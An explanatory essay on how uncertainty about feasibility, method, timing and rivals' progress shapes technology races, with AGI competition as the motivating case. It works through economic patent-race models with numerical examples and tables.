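# How technological uncertainty affects competition in races to develop general-purpose technologies

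## What kinds of uncertainty a technology race contains

In a technology race, developers such as firms, laboratories or governments compete to reach the same technical goal first. Economists have mainly studied races for patents, and political scientists have mainly studied races for weapons. In both kinds of race, much depends on what the developers do not know: whether the goal can be reached, which approach will work, how long the work will take and how far their rivals have got.

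The subject has become more urgent because leading AI laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Two separate questions matter in such a race: how many developers remain in contention (still investing and with a real chance of finishing first), and how hard they race. Two close rivals may race harder than ten distant ones, so we can infer little about effort from the number of racers alone.

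### Why a general-purpose technology is an unusual prize

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared the era of electricity with that of information technology, restate the three criteria: the technology should spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving and so keep getting cheaper to use, and make it easier to invent new products and processes. Electricity and the computer meet these criteria, but a new heart drug does not, however valuable it is, because other industries do not reorganise themselves around it.

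In the simplest economic model of a patent race, the first to cross a single finishing line gets an exclusive right for a term of years, and everyone else gets nothing. A race for a general-purpose technology differs first in the size of the prize, since the technology affects most of what an economy produces. Expectations for AGI are extreme. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to develop AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. That belief is not a measurement of the prize. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI company OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found the future character of AI so unclear that it allowed for incompatible views of how the technology would affect international security.

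Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explained why the inventor of a general-purpose technology also captures only part of its value. When the technology improves, firms in other sectors invent new uses for it, and demand from those uses pays for the next improvement. Each side makes the other's work more profitable, but neither can charge for the whole benefit. When a manufacturer redesigns its factory around electric motors, for example, much of the saving goes to the manufacturer rather than the motor's inventor. Something similar may hold among armed forces. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by a vice president of the research organisation RAND, draws on the history of military innovation to suggest that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. If so, finishing second has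 some value, whereas in the patent model it has none.

Finally, a general-purpose technology arrives in stages. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and more than half a century later James Watt's improvements made steam an economical source of power for factories. A developer that misses one stage can still enter at the next. To earn money from an early version, a developer usually has to sell it, which shows it to competitors. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

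These differences are one reason to be careful with the phrase "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. Many use the term "technology race" instead.

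### Four things a racer may not know

Feasibility uncertainty means not knowing whether anyone can reach the goal. Physicists faced it for decades with atomic energy. The discovery of radioactivity in 1896 revealed a vast store of energy inside atoms, and Einstein published his equation relating mass to energy in 1905. Yet physicists still had no clear idea how to put that energy to significant use, as Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* recounts. Scientists did not discover fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, until 1938.

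A developer can also be confident that the goal is achievable and still not know which approach will reach it. This is route uncertainty. For example, AI researchers could write human knowledge into their programs by hand, or they could give large neural networks (programs that adjust themselves to patterns in data) enough examples and computing power to learn for themselves. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage counts the superiority of learning as one of the field's two key insights of the past decade. Before that insight, a team that wrote rules by hand could not have made up for its choice by working faster.

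Timing uncertainty remains even when everyone knows what to do. A code-breaker who tries every possible key will find the right one, but it may turn up on the first day or the last. Much ordinary engineering is similar, because the method works but nobody knows how many faults the engineers will have to find and fix before the product works.

Rival uncertainty is uncertainty about the other racers rather than the technology. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and another contributor to the same collection, points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, since progress sits in datasets, private code and computing centres that outsiders cannot easily inspect. A state that cannot see its rival's position may rush to beat one that is barely moving, or ease off while a determined one overtakes it. Kreps concludes that a long, opaque approach to AGI is more dangerous than a quick one that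 the main players can observe. Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed itself leads developers to cut corners on safety. Both treat the pace of a race as separate from its visibility.

Different events resolve each kind of uncertainty. One successful demonstration by any developer shows everyone that the technology is feasible. Publication or espionage can reveal which route works. Uncertainty about rivals shrinks when developers publish test results or when outsiders can estimate how much computing power they use, and it can grow again as soon as this information stops being available. Uncertainty about timing disappears completely only when the race ends. Beliefs can also change before any of these events occur. Mitre told the senators that what nations believe about AGI's feasibility could become as important as the technology itself.

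### Knowing that and knowing how

News of a breakthrough may provide only an existence proof, which is public evidence that something is possible, without the method. It may also provide a recipe, which is public knowledge of the method in enough detail for a capable rival to follow. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 was an existence proof because it showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible, but not how to make one. A developer with only an existence proof must still search for a method, but it knows that one exists and can justify the cost of the search to its funders.

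Once developers have a recipe, they can progress faster by spending more. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to recognise when a crash programme could achieve AGI, explains this with the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may have to wait for a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs by a few exceptional thinkers. The atomic bomb was such a problem in 1932. Even a government willing to spend heavily would not have known what to spend on, because nobody had yet broken the task into sub-problems such as separating isotopes, working the metal and shaping the explosives. Once scientists have such a list, a large project can work on every item in parallel. By the paper's test, AGI would reach this point when adding resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American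 programme that built the bomb, could bring success within several years.

Competitors who know the same method can still differ in their ability to use it. Mitre notes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, and a method that requires enormous computing centres is open only to those who can pay for them, even if every detail is published.

### Two claims and their opposites

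The distinctions above let us state two claims fairly precisely. The claim about contention is that uncertainty keeps several developers in a race, because any of them could turn out to be right. The claim about speed is that once a working route is publicly known, the race becomes a speed contest, in which everyone follows much the same route, so resources and pace decide the order of finish.

Uncertainty about whether a technology can be built may draw developers into a race, but it may also keep them out, since few will pay to look for something that may not exist. Once the way to build it is publicly known, newcomers may enter because they no longer have to pay for the search, or everyone but the richest developer may give up. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some people expect rivals to imitate each AI breakthrough quickly, while others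 expect catching up to become slower and more expensive, leaving the first mover with a lasting advantage.

All of these could be true under different conditions, as a simple example shows. Suppose a leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth 100, and staying in the race costs each of them 15. If both follow one known route, the leader wins nine times in ten. Now suppose there are two possible routes, exactly one of which works, and each developer can try only one. If they choose different routes, each has an even chance of winning. The laggard stays in the race whenever its expected gain exceeds its cost.

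| Situation | Laggard's expected gain | Cost of staying | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known route | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 15 | leaves |
| Two possible routes, one of which works | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 15 | stays |
| Two possible routes, with one chance in five that either works | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 15 | leaves |
| One known route, cheaper to follow because the method is public | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 5 | stays |
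| One known route, with a second prize worth 20 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 | 15 | stays |

Uncertainty about which route works keeps the laggard in the race, but adding doubt about feasibility drives out both the laggard and the leader, whose expected gain also falls to 10. A claim that "uncertainty" keeps developers in the race is therefore uninformative unless it specifies which kind. The effect of route uncertainty also depends on the leader's budget. A leader that could afford to try both routes would take away most of the laggard's chance, even if neither had learned more about which route works.

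The last two rows matter most for general-purpose technologies, because their products tend to reveal the methods behind them and finishing second has some value. In both rows, if the route is known, a developer that would drop out under the plain patent model stays in the race.

None of these sums measures how much effort the developers put in. If the laggard leaves, the leader may slow down because it no longer faces competition. If the laggard stays close behind, both may spend far more than they would alone. A public route could therefore cause intense racing between near equals but very little when one developer has a secure lead.

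### Fission in 1938 and AGI today

The February 2025 RAND paper by Mitre and Joel Predd, which has the same title as the Senate testimony Mitre based on it, contrasts the discovery of fission with the present state of AI. Fission showed physicists a route to a weapon, but there has been no comparable moment for AGI. In a video that accompanied the testimony, Mitre still urged the US government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which would make little sense if anyone had already found one. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd's essay introducing RAND's work on the subject, describes the threshold to AGI as unknown and perhaps unknowable. Developers may therefore disagree about whether one of them has reached it, whereas it is clear whether a bomb has exploded.

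According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, a newer RAND paper also treats the path to superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) as uncertain, and advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open.

The contrast is useful but overstated on both sides. Fission gave physicists a direction but far from complete instructions. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a scholarly study of the public reaction in 1939, found that people commonly knew an immensely destructive bomb had come closer, yet the bomb programmes still had to find out how to produce the material for one. Some specialists, including Brundage, think the route to AGI is already largely clear. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a race that relies on known mathematics and model designs, in which data, chips and scale make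 the difference.

The right policy depends on which view is correct. Gibbons reports that in 2024 a US commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for racing to advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *Roadmap to a Roadmap* implies that such a programme can speed up development only after someone has identified the sub-problems.

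### What models, experiments and history can establish

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) formally models two states, one ahead and one behind, that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of circumstances in which a pause is rational. This result holds for states that reason and value outcomes as the model assumes, but the model cannot show that any actual government does so.

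Experiments can show causes, but in small settings. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played for at least five rounds, after which the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The experimenters therefore knew exactly how uncertain the length of the race was, which no historian can know about a real race. An experimenter can also change one such probability, hold everything else fixed and observe what the players do. But experiments are less realistic, since nobody in a laboratory is spending a national budget or years of a career. Statistical studies of industries fall between historical studies and experiments. They cover many real firms, but the researcher has to find a proxy for uncertainty in the records and cannot control the uncertainty itself.

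Historical technology races had real stakes, but there are very few of them to study. The philosopher Ord (2022), writing about the atomic bomb, warns that the development of a world-changing technology depends partly on chance and might go differently even in the same circumstances. He also lists ways the circumstances will differ for AI, including that more companies will probably be involved and that the world will not be on the brink of total war. Hatz is more hopeful about such comparisons, arguing that historians can still learn from a nuclear policy that succeeded in its day but would fail for AI, provided they can identify which difference between the two technologies would make it fail.

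## Models in which the route is known and only the finishing time is uncertain

In the simplest economic models of a patent race, every firm knows that the invention is possible and what kind of work will produce it, but none knows when the work will succeed. Because only the timing is uncertain, these models provide a direct test of the claim that a known route turns a race into a contest of speed and drives out firms that fall behind. In some of the models, any number of firms race to the end, while in others a lead of a single day is enough to make every other firm drop out.

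### Races without memory

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm decides only how much to spend on research at the start. Spending more raises the firm's hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not yet succeeded. A firm with a constant hazard rate h succeeds by time t with probability 1 − e^(−ht), and takes an average of 1/h to succeed.

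Suppose firms 1 and 2 have hazard rates h1 and h2. In any short period, their chances of finishing are in the ratio h1 to h2, so firm 1 wins with probability h1/(h1 + h2). With rates of 0.6 and 0.4 a year, the faster firm wins 60% of the time. The race lasts a year on average, whereas the faster firm working alone would take about 20 months.

A constant hazard rate means that past work counts for nothing. Imagine a code-breaker who picks keys at random and keeps no list of those already tried. After ten years this code-breaker is no closer to the answer than a newcomer who started this morning. Economists call such a race memoryless. Nobody can ever be ahead in it, so nobody can use a lead to frighten a rival away. (The constant rate also assumes that the goal is reachable, because a firm with doubts about that would lose hope as its failures piled up.)

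How an extra rival affects each firm's spending depends on when the firms pay. In Loury's model, firms commit all their money at the start of the race. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of the prize without lowering its costs, so each firm spends less, although total spending normally rises and the invention tends to arrive sooner. In Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation, also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms pay as they go and stop paying once anyone wins. An extra rival shortens the race, which cuts each firm's expected costs as well as its expected reward, and each firm spends more rather than less. A developer that must build an expensive plant before it can begin resembles Loury's firm, while one that mostly pays monthly salaries resembles Lee and Wilde's.

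In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let firms change their effort during the race. She found, as Lee and Wilde had, that more rivals make each firm work harder when the winner gets a perfect patent. If the race has no deadline, each of n firms expects a profit equal to the patent's value divided by 2n − 1. Each firm therefore expects a third of the patent's value in a race of two and a nineteenth in a race of ten, where it works about 42% harder. Because the expected profit never reaches zero, there is no limit to the number of firms that will enter.

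That last result depends heavily on the assumption in Reinganum's model that a very small research effort costs almost nothing, which means a firm can always afford to take part on some scale. If each firm instead had to pay an entry fee worth a tenth of the patent, the same formula implies that five firms could enter at a profit, but a sixth would make all of them lose money.

Reinganum also considered imitators, which matter for a general-purpose technology because finishing second still has some value. The more an imitator can earn, the more slowly every firm works. Even when imitators earn as much as the inventor, firms still do some research, since a firm that waited might find that nobody had succeeded. With imitation, extra rivals no longer always make every firm work harder. In one of Reinganum's examples, firms share the market after the invention, so each new rival shrinks the shares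 and each firm does less research. Lee, who co-developed the pay-as-you-go model, had already called the winner-takes-all assumption clearly unrealistic in a 1978 doctoral thesis, *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development*.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly by more than is worthwhile for society. They also found that firms may take too few risks.

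### How a day's head start can end a race

The memoryless models rule out leads by assumption. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied races in which experience matters. In their basic model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. All firms work at the same fixed intensity, so a firm that starts later never catches up in experience, though it may still finish first by luck.

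They then add the conditions that a firm alone in the race expects a profit and that two firms that both stay until the end each expect a loss. Under these conditions, preemption takes its most extreme form, in which the firm that starts first does all the research and the other never begins, however small the head start.

A numerical example, which is simpler than the original model and ignores interest, shows why. The prize is worth 100. A developer must first spend a year on preparation, at a cost of 50 and with no chance of success. After that it pays 10 a year and succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. A lone developer expects to wait two years after its preparation, so its expected profit is 100 − 20 − 50 = 30. If two developers stay to the end, each wins half the time and the expected wait is one year, so each expects 50 − 10 − 50 = −10.

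Suppose one developer starts a day before the other. At the outset, both would lose money if neither left the race. But money already spent no longer affects the decision to continue. After about ten weeks the leader has spent 10 of the 50, and the remaining 40 equals what it can expect to recover even with a rival in the race. From then on it will stay whatever the rival does. The rival is a day behind, so on that day it still expects a small loss from continuing and would leave. Both developers can work this out before the race begins, so the rival never starts and saves ten weeks of spending.

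Fudenberg and colleagues rule out empty threats by allowing only plans that a firm would still want to carry out when the time came. Their reasoning depends on this restriction, because if the laggard could commit to staying in the race whatever happened, the leader might drop out instead.

Preemption also depends on an early period of losses, when firms sink money before they have much chance of success. By contrast, in a memoryless race where firms pay as they go and have no preparation costs, a second firm halves both the first firm's chance of winning and its expected costs, so research that is profitable for one firm is profitable for two.

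### Ways back into the race

In this model, a firm that is behind can win but can never become the favourite, and Fudenberg and colleagues argue that this is why it gives up. They describe two changes that make leapfrogging possible, either of which can restore competition.

One approach is to split the work into stages, so that firms need a preliminary discovery before they can start developing the final product. The less experienced firm may make the discovery first. Its chance of completing the product then jumps, while its more experienced rival is still at the first stage and may now be the one to leave. Depending on the values assumed, a laggard may drop out at once, compete for a limited period, or stay to the end unless its rival makes the discovery early. An early discovery is worth more than a late one because, after a certain time, the other firm has enough experience to continue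 even if its rival makes the discovery first.

In this model, when one firm makes the preliminary discovery, its rival learns that it has happened but not how to repeat it. This news resembles an existence proof, except that feasibility was never in doubt, and it can drive the rival out of the race. By this logic, publishing the method would keep the rival in, because both firms would then be in the second stage. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues solve most fully, two firms in that stage both expect a profit and both stay.

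The other change delays the news about rivals. The amount of work is fixed, and the research involves no luck. In each period a firm can do nothing, advance one step, or sprint two steps at more than double the cost of one. It sees how far its rival had got by the end of the previous period, but not what the rival is doing now. Firms that are level both sprint, as long as the finish is not too far away. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one step per period. If the firms start level, the typical result is a burst of costly research followed by a monopoly.

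A leader one step ahead may sprint even when its rival will almost certainly quit. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 4, a sprint costs 10, the leader has three steps to go and the laggard has four. If the laggard were certain to quit, the leader would take its time, but then the laggard could sprint and draw level. Both firms therefore randomize. With these figures, the leader sprints three-quarters of the time and the laggard quits about 96% of the time. The leader loses 44 if it is caught but only 2 if it sprints unnecessarily, so even a small risk of pursuit gives it reason to sprint.

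Uncertainty about a rival's progress therefore helps keep this race open. The sooner firms learn of each other's progress, the smaller the gap at which a laggard gives up, and when they can observe each other instantly, the smallest lead is decisive again. A larger prize makes level firms compete for longer and makes a laggard one step behind more likely to try to catch up, but it has no effect on a laggard two steps behind.

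### Many stages and the advantage of speed

Known routes in engineering often consist of many steps, each of which a capable team will eventually complete. The more steps there are, the less luck affects the outcome of the race.

If the two developers' hazard rates of 0.6 and 0.4 apply to each stage instead, the next stage completed by either developer has a 60% chance of being the faster one's. The faster developer then wins a race to five stages about 73% of the time and a race to 25 stages about 92% of the time. Its speed advantage is the same in both races, but good and bad luck cancel out more over the longer one.

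| Stages to complete | Faster developer wins | Slower developer wins | Slower developer's expected gain from a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40 |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 27 |
| 25 | 92% | 8% | 8 |

If staying in the race costs 15, as in the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, the slower developer will enter a race of one stage or five but not a race of 25. This is the strongest argument in these models for the claim about speed, but it requires a substantial difference in pace. With hazard rates of 0.52 and 0.48, the faster developer wins only about 61% of races to 25 stages, so it is still worthwhile for its rival to stay.

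Money is one source of such a difference. *The Role of Financing Constraints in Patent Races* models firms that must borrow from an investor who cannot check how hard they work. In the model, a firm's chance of winning rises with the cash it holds before the race and falls with the cash its rivals hold. Data on American pharmaceutical patents awarded between 1975 and 1999 fit this prediction.

Unlike a speed advantage, a head start is worth more when less of the race remains. If two developers are equally fast, a one-stage lead gives the leader a 56% chance of winning when the laggard has 25 stages left, 64% when it has five left and 75% when it has two left.

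*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) lets competitors choose their effort as the race unfolds, whereas the models discussed so far fix their speeds. In its main model, the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. Later researchers tested this prediction in the laboratory. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* presents a related model with two stages of innovation, in which the leader also invests more and firms compete harder in the second stage.

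The leader works harder partly because effort is worth more near the end. A firm one step from the finish can win the prize by completing that step, while a firm two steps away can only improve its position in the race. The leader therefore tends to pull away, and the multi-stage example understates its advantage by assuming that it works no harder than its rivals. The prediction about the gap also supports the earlier suggestion that firms race hardest when they are nearly level.

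### Laggards that work harder

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who tries harder. The paper was motivated by the observation that firms that fall behind often seem to respond by trying to catch up. For example, when the chip company Transmeta unveiled a power-saving processor in 2000, Intel promised to match its power consumption the following year. Doraszelski also cites statistical studies of disk drives and high-end computers that found the same behavior.

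In this model a firm's hazard rate is the sum of one part from its current research and another from its stock of knowledge, which current research adds to and which fades over time. The stock can produce the invention at any moment, even if the firm does little new work. Only a firm with a large stock can therefore ease off and still have a good chance of winning.

The equations have no closed-form solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. In half of these, each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate, and the follower always spends more than the leader. In the other half, each extra unit adds more than the one before, which gives the leader more reason to invest as its knowledge grows. The follower spends more than the leader at every point in only 13% of these cases. Often the follower spends less than the leader at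 first and more once it has built up a fair amount of knowledge.

A follower can invest more than the leader and still be more likely to lose. In one simulation, the leader starts with a large stock of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout and narrows the gap, but its overall chance of winning is still only 28%. The leader eases off because it loses so little by doing so. The result also depends on how accumulated knowledge and current investment combine in the hazard rate. Doraszelski points out that if old knowledge were useless without current work, the leader would have more reason to keep investing, and the pattern would shift back towards one in which the leader pulls away.

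The disagreement with Harris and Vickers is thus partly about what kind of project the firms are running. A search in which accumulated knowledge might bring success any day is closer to Doraszelski's model, while a project with many publicly known steps left to complete is closer to the multi-stage models, in which no amount of knowledge wins the race until the last step is done. Another reason not to read Doraszelski's result as evidence that laggards stay in contention is that, as in Reinganum's model, a small research effort costs almost nothing, so no firm has to choose between spending heavily and leaving. The model shows how hard a laggard works if it stays, but not whether an expensive race would drive it out.

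Doraszelski, like Reinganum, finds that as the loser's reward rises towards the winner's, both firms do less research and the race turns into a waiting game. A valuable second prize can therefore keep more developers in the race while giving all of them less reason to hurry.

### Laggards that gamble

A competitor that has fallen behind and cannot win by speed may still win by taking risks. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two competitors who can see each other's progress. Each can advance at a steady pace, make a risky move that might carry it far forward or set it back, or drop out. In the basic version, only the competitor in front can succeed, and the winner takes everything.

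The follower always gambles, even when gambling slows it down on average, until it falls so far behind that it quits. Steady progress would leave it in second place, where it cannot win, and it can limit its losses by quitting if the gamble goes badly. The leader normally chooses steady progress. But if the gamble is moderately better than steady progress, the leader will also take it when the follower is close to quitting, in the hope of pushing the follower out.

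A follower will tolerate a larger gap when the prize is larger relative to the cost of competing, and a smaller gap when the gamble is worse. If there is no gamble at all in Liu's model, even the smallest lead makes the follower quit. The result that holds "no matter how bad the gamble" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a follower with only terrible gambles available will quit after falling slightly behind.

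*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* likewise finds that a follower is more likely than a leader to choose the riskier of two paths that take the same effort on average. In both models, the follower has a second way to make progress that a pure speed contest would not offer. A public recipe does not necessarily remove this option, since it may encourage the leader to use the recipe and leave the untried alternatives to the follower.

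### How many developers a known route can support

Preemption requires a race that is profitable for one firm and unprofitable for two, so whether a known route narrows the field depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of competing. In the earlier example of a year's preparation, a lone developer would spend 20 after preparing. If n equally fast developers stay to the end, each expects to win 1/n of the prize and pay 1/n of that 20, but each must also pay for its own preparation in full. All of them can expect a profit as long as (prize − 20)/n is greater than the cost of preparation.

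| Prize | Cost of preparation | Most developers that can all expect a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | none |
| 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 200 | 50 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 19 |
| 100 | 25 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 |

If the prize is 100 and preparation costs 50, one developer has the field to itself, as Fudenberg and colleagues would predict. If the prize is 200, a second developer can start a day late and still expect to make money, so the leader cannot drive it out. In this second case, knowing the route does not narrow the field.

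In this example, halving the cost of preparation, as a public recipe might do for newcomers, makes room for three developers, just as doubling the prize does. But a prize ten times larger supports no extra developers if the cost of preparation also rises tenfold, as the last row shows.

These figures assume that the developers are equally fast. A slower developer, one with a lower hazard rate, needs a larger prize, especially when the race has many stages. In the race to 25 stages, it wins about 8% of the time, so if staying in costs 15, it needs a prize of more than 190 to make the race worthwhile. In a single-stage race at the same cost, a prize of 38 would be enough.

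## Models in which nobody knows whether the goal can be reached

When a goal may be impossible, each failure is evidence that it cannot be reached, and developers that see the same failures may give up together. Economists have modelled such races since the early 1990s, and many of their results contradict the simple claim that uncertainty keeps developers in the race.

### How failures change beliefs

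Suppose two developers believe there is a 50% chance that a goal is feasible. If it is, each has a 10% chance of reaching it in every period. Both see all the results.

If the goal is feasible, both developers fail in a given period with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it is infeasible, they are certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the belief that the goal is feasible after t periods without success:

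0.5 × 0.81^t / (0.5 × 0.81^t + 0.5)

After ten periods, 0.81^t is about 0.12, and the belief that the goal can be reached has fallen to about 11%. A success by either developer would immediately raise that belief to 100%, because it would prove that the goal can be reached.

| Periods without success | Belief that the goal is feasible | Each developer's chance of success in the next period |
|---|---|---|
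| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.15% |

If each attempt costs 1 and the winner's prize is 50, another attempt is worthwhile only while the developers believe the goal has more than a roughly 20% chance of being feasible. Both therefore quit after seven unsuccessful periods, having made 14 attempts between them. A developer working alone would also make 14 attempts, but over 14 periods, so in this example a second developer speeds up the search without increasing the number of attempts before quitting. If the goal is feasible, there is a 23% chance that all 14 attempts fail and the developers abandon it.

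Failures are less informative when success would be rare even if the goal could be reached. If each developer had a 1% chance of success per period, ten periods without success would lower the belief that the goal can be reached from 50% to 45%.

Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms adjust their spending as they learn. Firms that keep failing become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. For any given belief about whether the goal can be reached, extra rivals tend to make each firm spend more. But they also change how quickly firms become pessimistic, so spending per firm is not always higher in a race with more firms.

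Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, derives exact formulas for a similar race. Each firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if the goal were known to be feasible, multiplied by its current belief that the goal is feasible. Adding rivals raises each firm's effort at the start but lowers it in the long run, because more firms accumulate failures faster.

Doubt also reduces the number of firms that enter. When the entry fee is a tenth of the prize, five firms can enter at a profit under Reinganum's formula. Under Hussain's extension of that formula, only three can if they believe the goal has a 50% chance of being feasible, and two can only if they put that chance at 30% or higher.

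All these calculations assume that everyone can recognise a success. Hussain gives the example of cold fusion, which two scientists at the University of Utah announced in 1989 after a single experiment, partly because they feared that an Italian team would beat them. Other researchers rushed to repeat the experiment, most of them failed, and interest faded. An apparent existence proof can therefore draw developers into a race that they later abandon.

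### When a rival gets halfway

Many projects have an intermediate stage. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's completion of this stage is both discouraging and encouraging to the others. The rival is now ahead, which lowers their chance of winning, but its success also suggests that the project is easier than they had feared.

In earlier models, every firm already knew that the goal was feasible, so the models included only the discouraging effect. In one of them, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a tiny lead could drive a rival out.

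*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) shows when each effect is stronger. Two firms must complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to finish both takes the whole prize. The technology either works for both firms in both stages or doesn't work at all, so one success in research proves that development is possible too. Each firm sees its rival's efforts and results, and can stop work and return later.

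We can solve the model backwards from the end. Suppose again that each attempt costs 1 and succeeds 10% of the time if the technology works. If both firms have reached development, both work at full effort and each expects a profit of about (prize − 10.5)/2.

Now suppose that only one firm, the leader, has reached development. The laggard benefits from an attempt only if it succeeds in research while the leader fails in development, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The firms are then level. The laggard therefore stays in the race if

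0.09 × (prize − 10.5)/2 ≥ 1,

which requires a prize of at least 32.7. With a success probability p and a cost c per attempt, the general threshold is

2c/[p(2 − p)] + 2c/[p(1 − p)].

If the prize is below the threshold, the laggard quits as soon as the leader advances. If the prize is above it, both stay in the race and work at full effort.

The threshold does not depend on how likely the firms originally thought success was, because once the leader has proved the technology feasible, the laggard faces the same decision as if nobody had ever doubted it. Whether the laggard stays in this race therefore depends on the size of the prize. The earlier uncertainty only determines how much the news changes the laggard's prospects.

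With a prize of 60, for example, a laggard expects a profit of about 6.5 after its rival advances. If both firms had been certain all along that the goal was feasible, each would have expected about 17 while they were level, so the rival's success lowers the laggard's expected profit. But if both were about to give up, each expected almost nothing, and the same success raises it. Dosis and Muthoo see this second pattern in physicists' rush into high-temperature superconductivity after its discovery.

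### Why a larger prize can stop the search

The leader's expected profit drops suddenly when the prize passes the threshold of 32.7, because the laggard no longer quits. Just below the threshold, the laggard quits, so the leader is certain to win eventually and spends 10 on average, for an expected profit of 22.7. Just above it, the leader wins only 76% of the time, which lowers its expected winnings to 25. The race is also shorter, which cuts the leader's expected spending to 7.8, but its expected profit is still only 17.2. The prize would have to rise to about 40 to make up the loss.

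Firms anticipate this while both are still in the research stage. A firm will search only if the product of its belief, its 10% chance of success and the leader's expected profit is at least the cost of 1. At the threshold, the lowest belief at which any firm will search therefore jumps from 44% to 58%. The results for two firms that start with a belief of 50% are as follows.

| Prize | Laggard's response if its rival advances | Leader's expected profit | Lowest belief at which firms search | Does the search begin? |
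|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | quits | 22.0 | 45% | yes |
| 34 | stays | 18.2 | 55% | no |
| 37 | stays | 20.5 | 49% | yes |

Raising the prize from 32 to 34 makes a laggard willing to stay in the race but prevents the race from starting. Dosis and Muthoo describe the same effect in reverse, with a recession that makes a product less valuable but can lead firms to do more research on it. In the numerical example here, a larger prize prevents the race only within a narrow range of values, and a prize several times larger would support both the search and the competition that follows.

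With a prize of 34, competing firms stop searching when their belief that the technology can work falls to 55%, whereas a single owner of both laboratories would continue until it fell to 42%. Dosis and Muthoo attribute the difference to free-riding, since the first firm to succeed pays to find out whether the technology works and its rival learns the answer for free.

In this model, the leader's success proves only that the research stage can be completed, and the laggard must still complete it for itself. We can extend the calculation to a case where the leader's success also gives its rival the method immediately. The firms would then enter development together, each expecting a profit of 11.7 from a prize of 34, and a firm would search only if it thought the probability that the goal could be reached was above 85%. So publishing a method can keep rivals in a race, but expecting it to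 become public can discourage firms from looking for it.

### Letting others do the searching

Free-riding is easiest to see when there is no reward for being first. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) study this case in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Economists call a problem a "bandit", after the slot machine, when the only way to learn whether an option works is to try it.

One example is a group of oil companies that can drill at an established site or explore a new one. The new site is either richer than the old one or barren. Every company sees the others' results, and as soon as one strikes oil at the new site, all of them drill there. Each company would therefore prefer the others to pay for the exploration.

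Suppose a good new site yields twice as much on average as the old one, and the rate of finds at a good site equals the rate at which the companies discount future income. By the formulas of Keller and colleagues, two cooperating companies would explore at full effort until the probability they assigned to the site being good fell to 25%. Acting separately, they would begin to cut back at about 46% and stop at 33%, where a company on its own would also stop. Ten cooperating companies would continue down to about 8%, but ten self-interested ones that all follow the same strategy would still stop at 33%. So if nobody strikes oil, self-interested companies do the same total amount of exploration however many take part.

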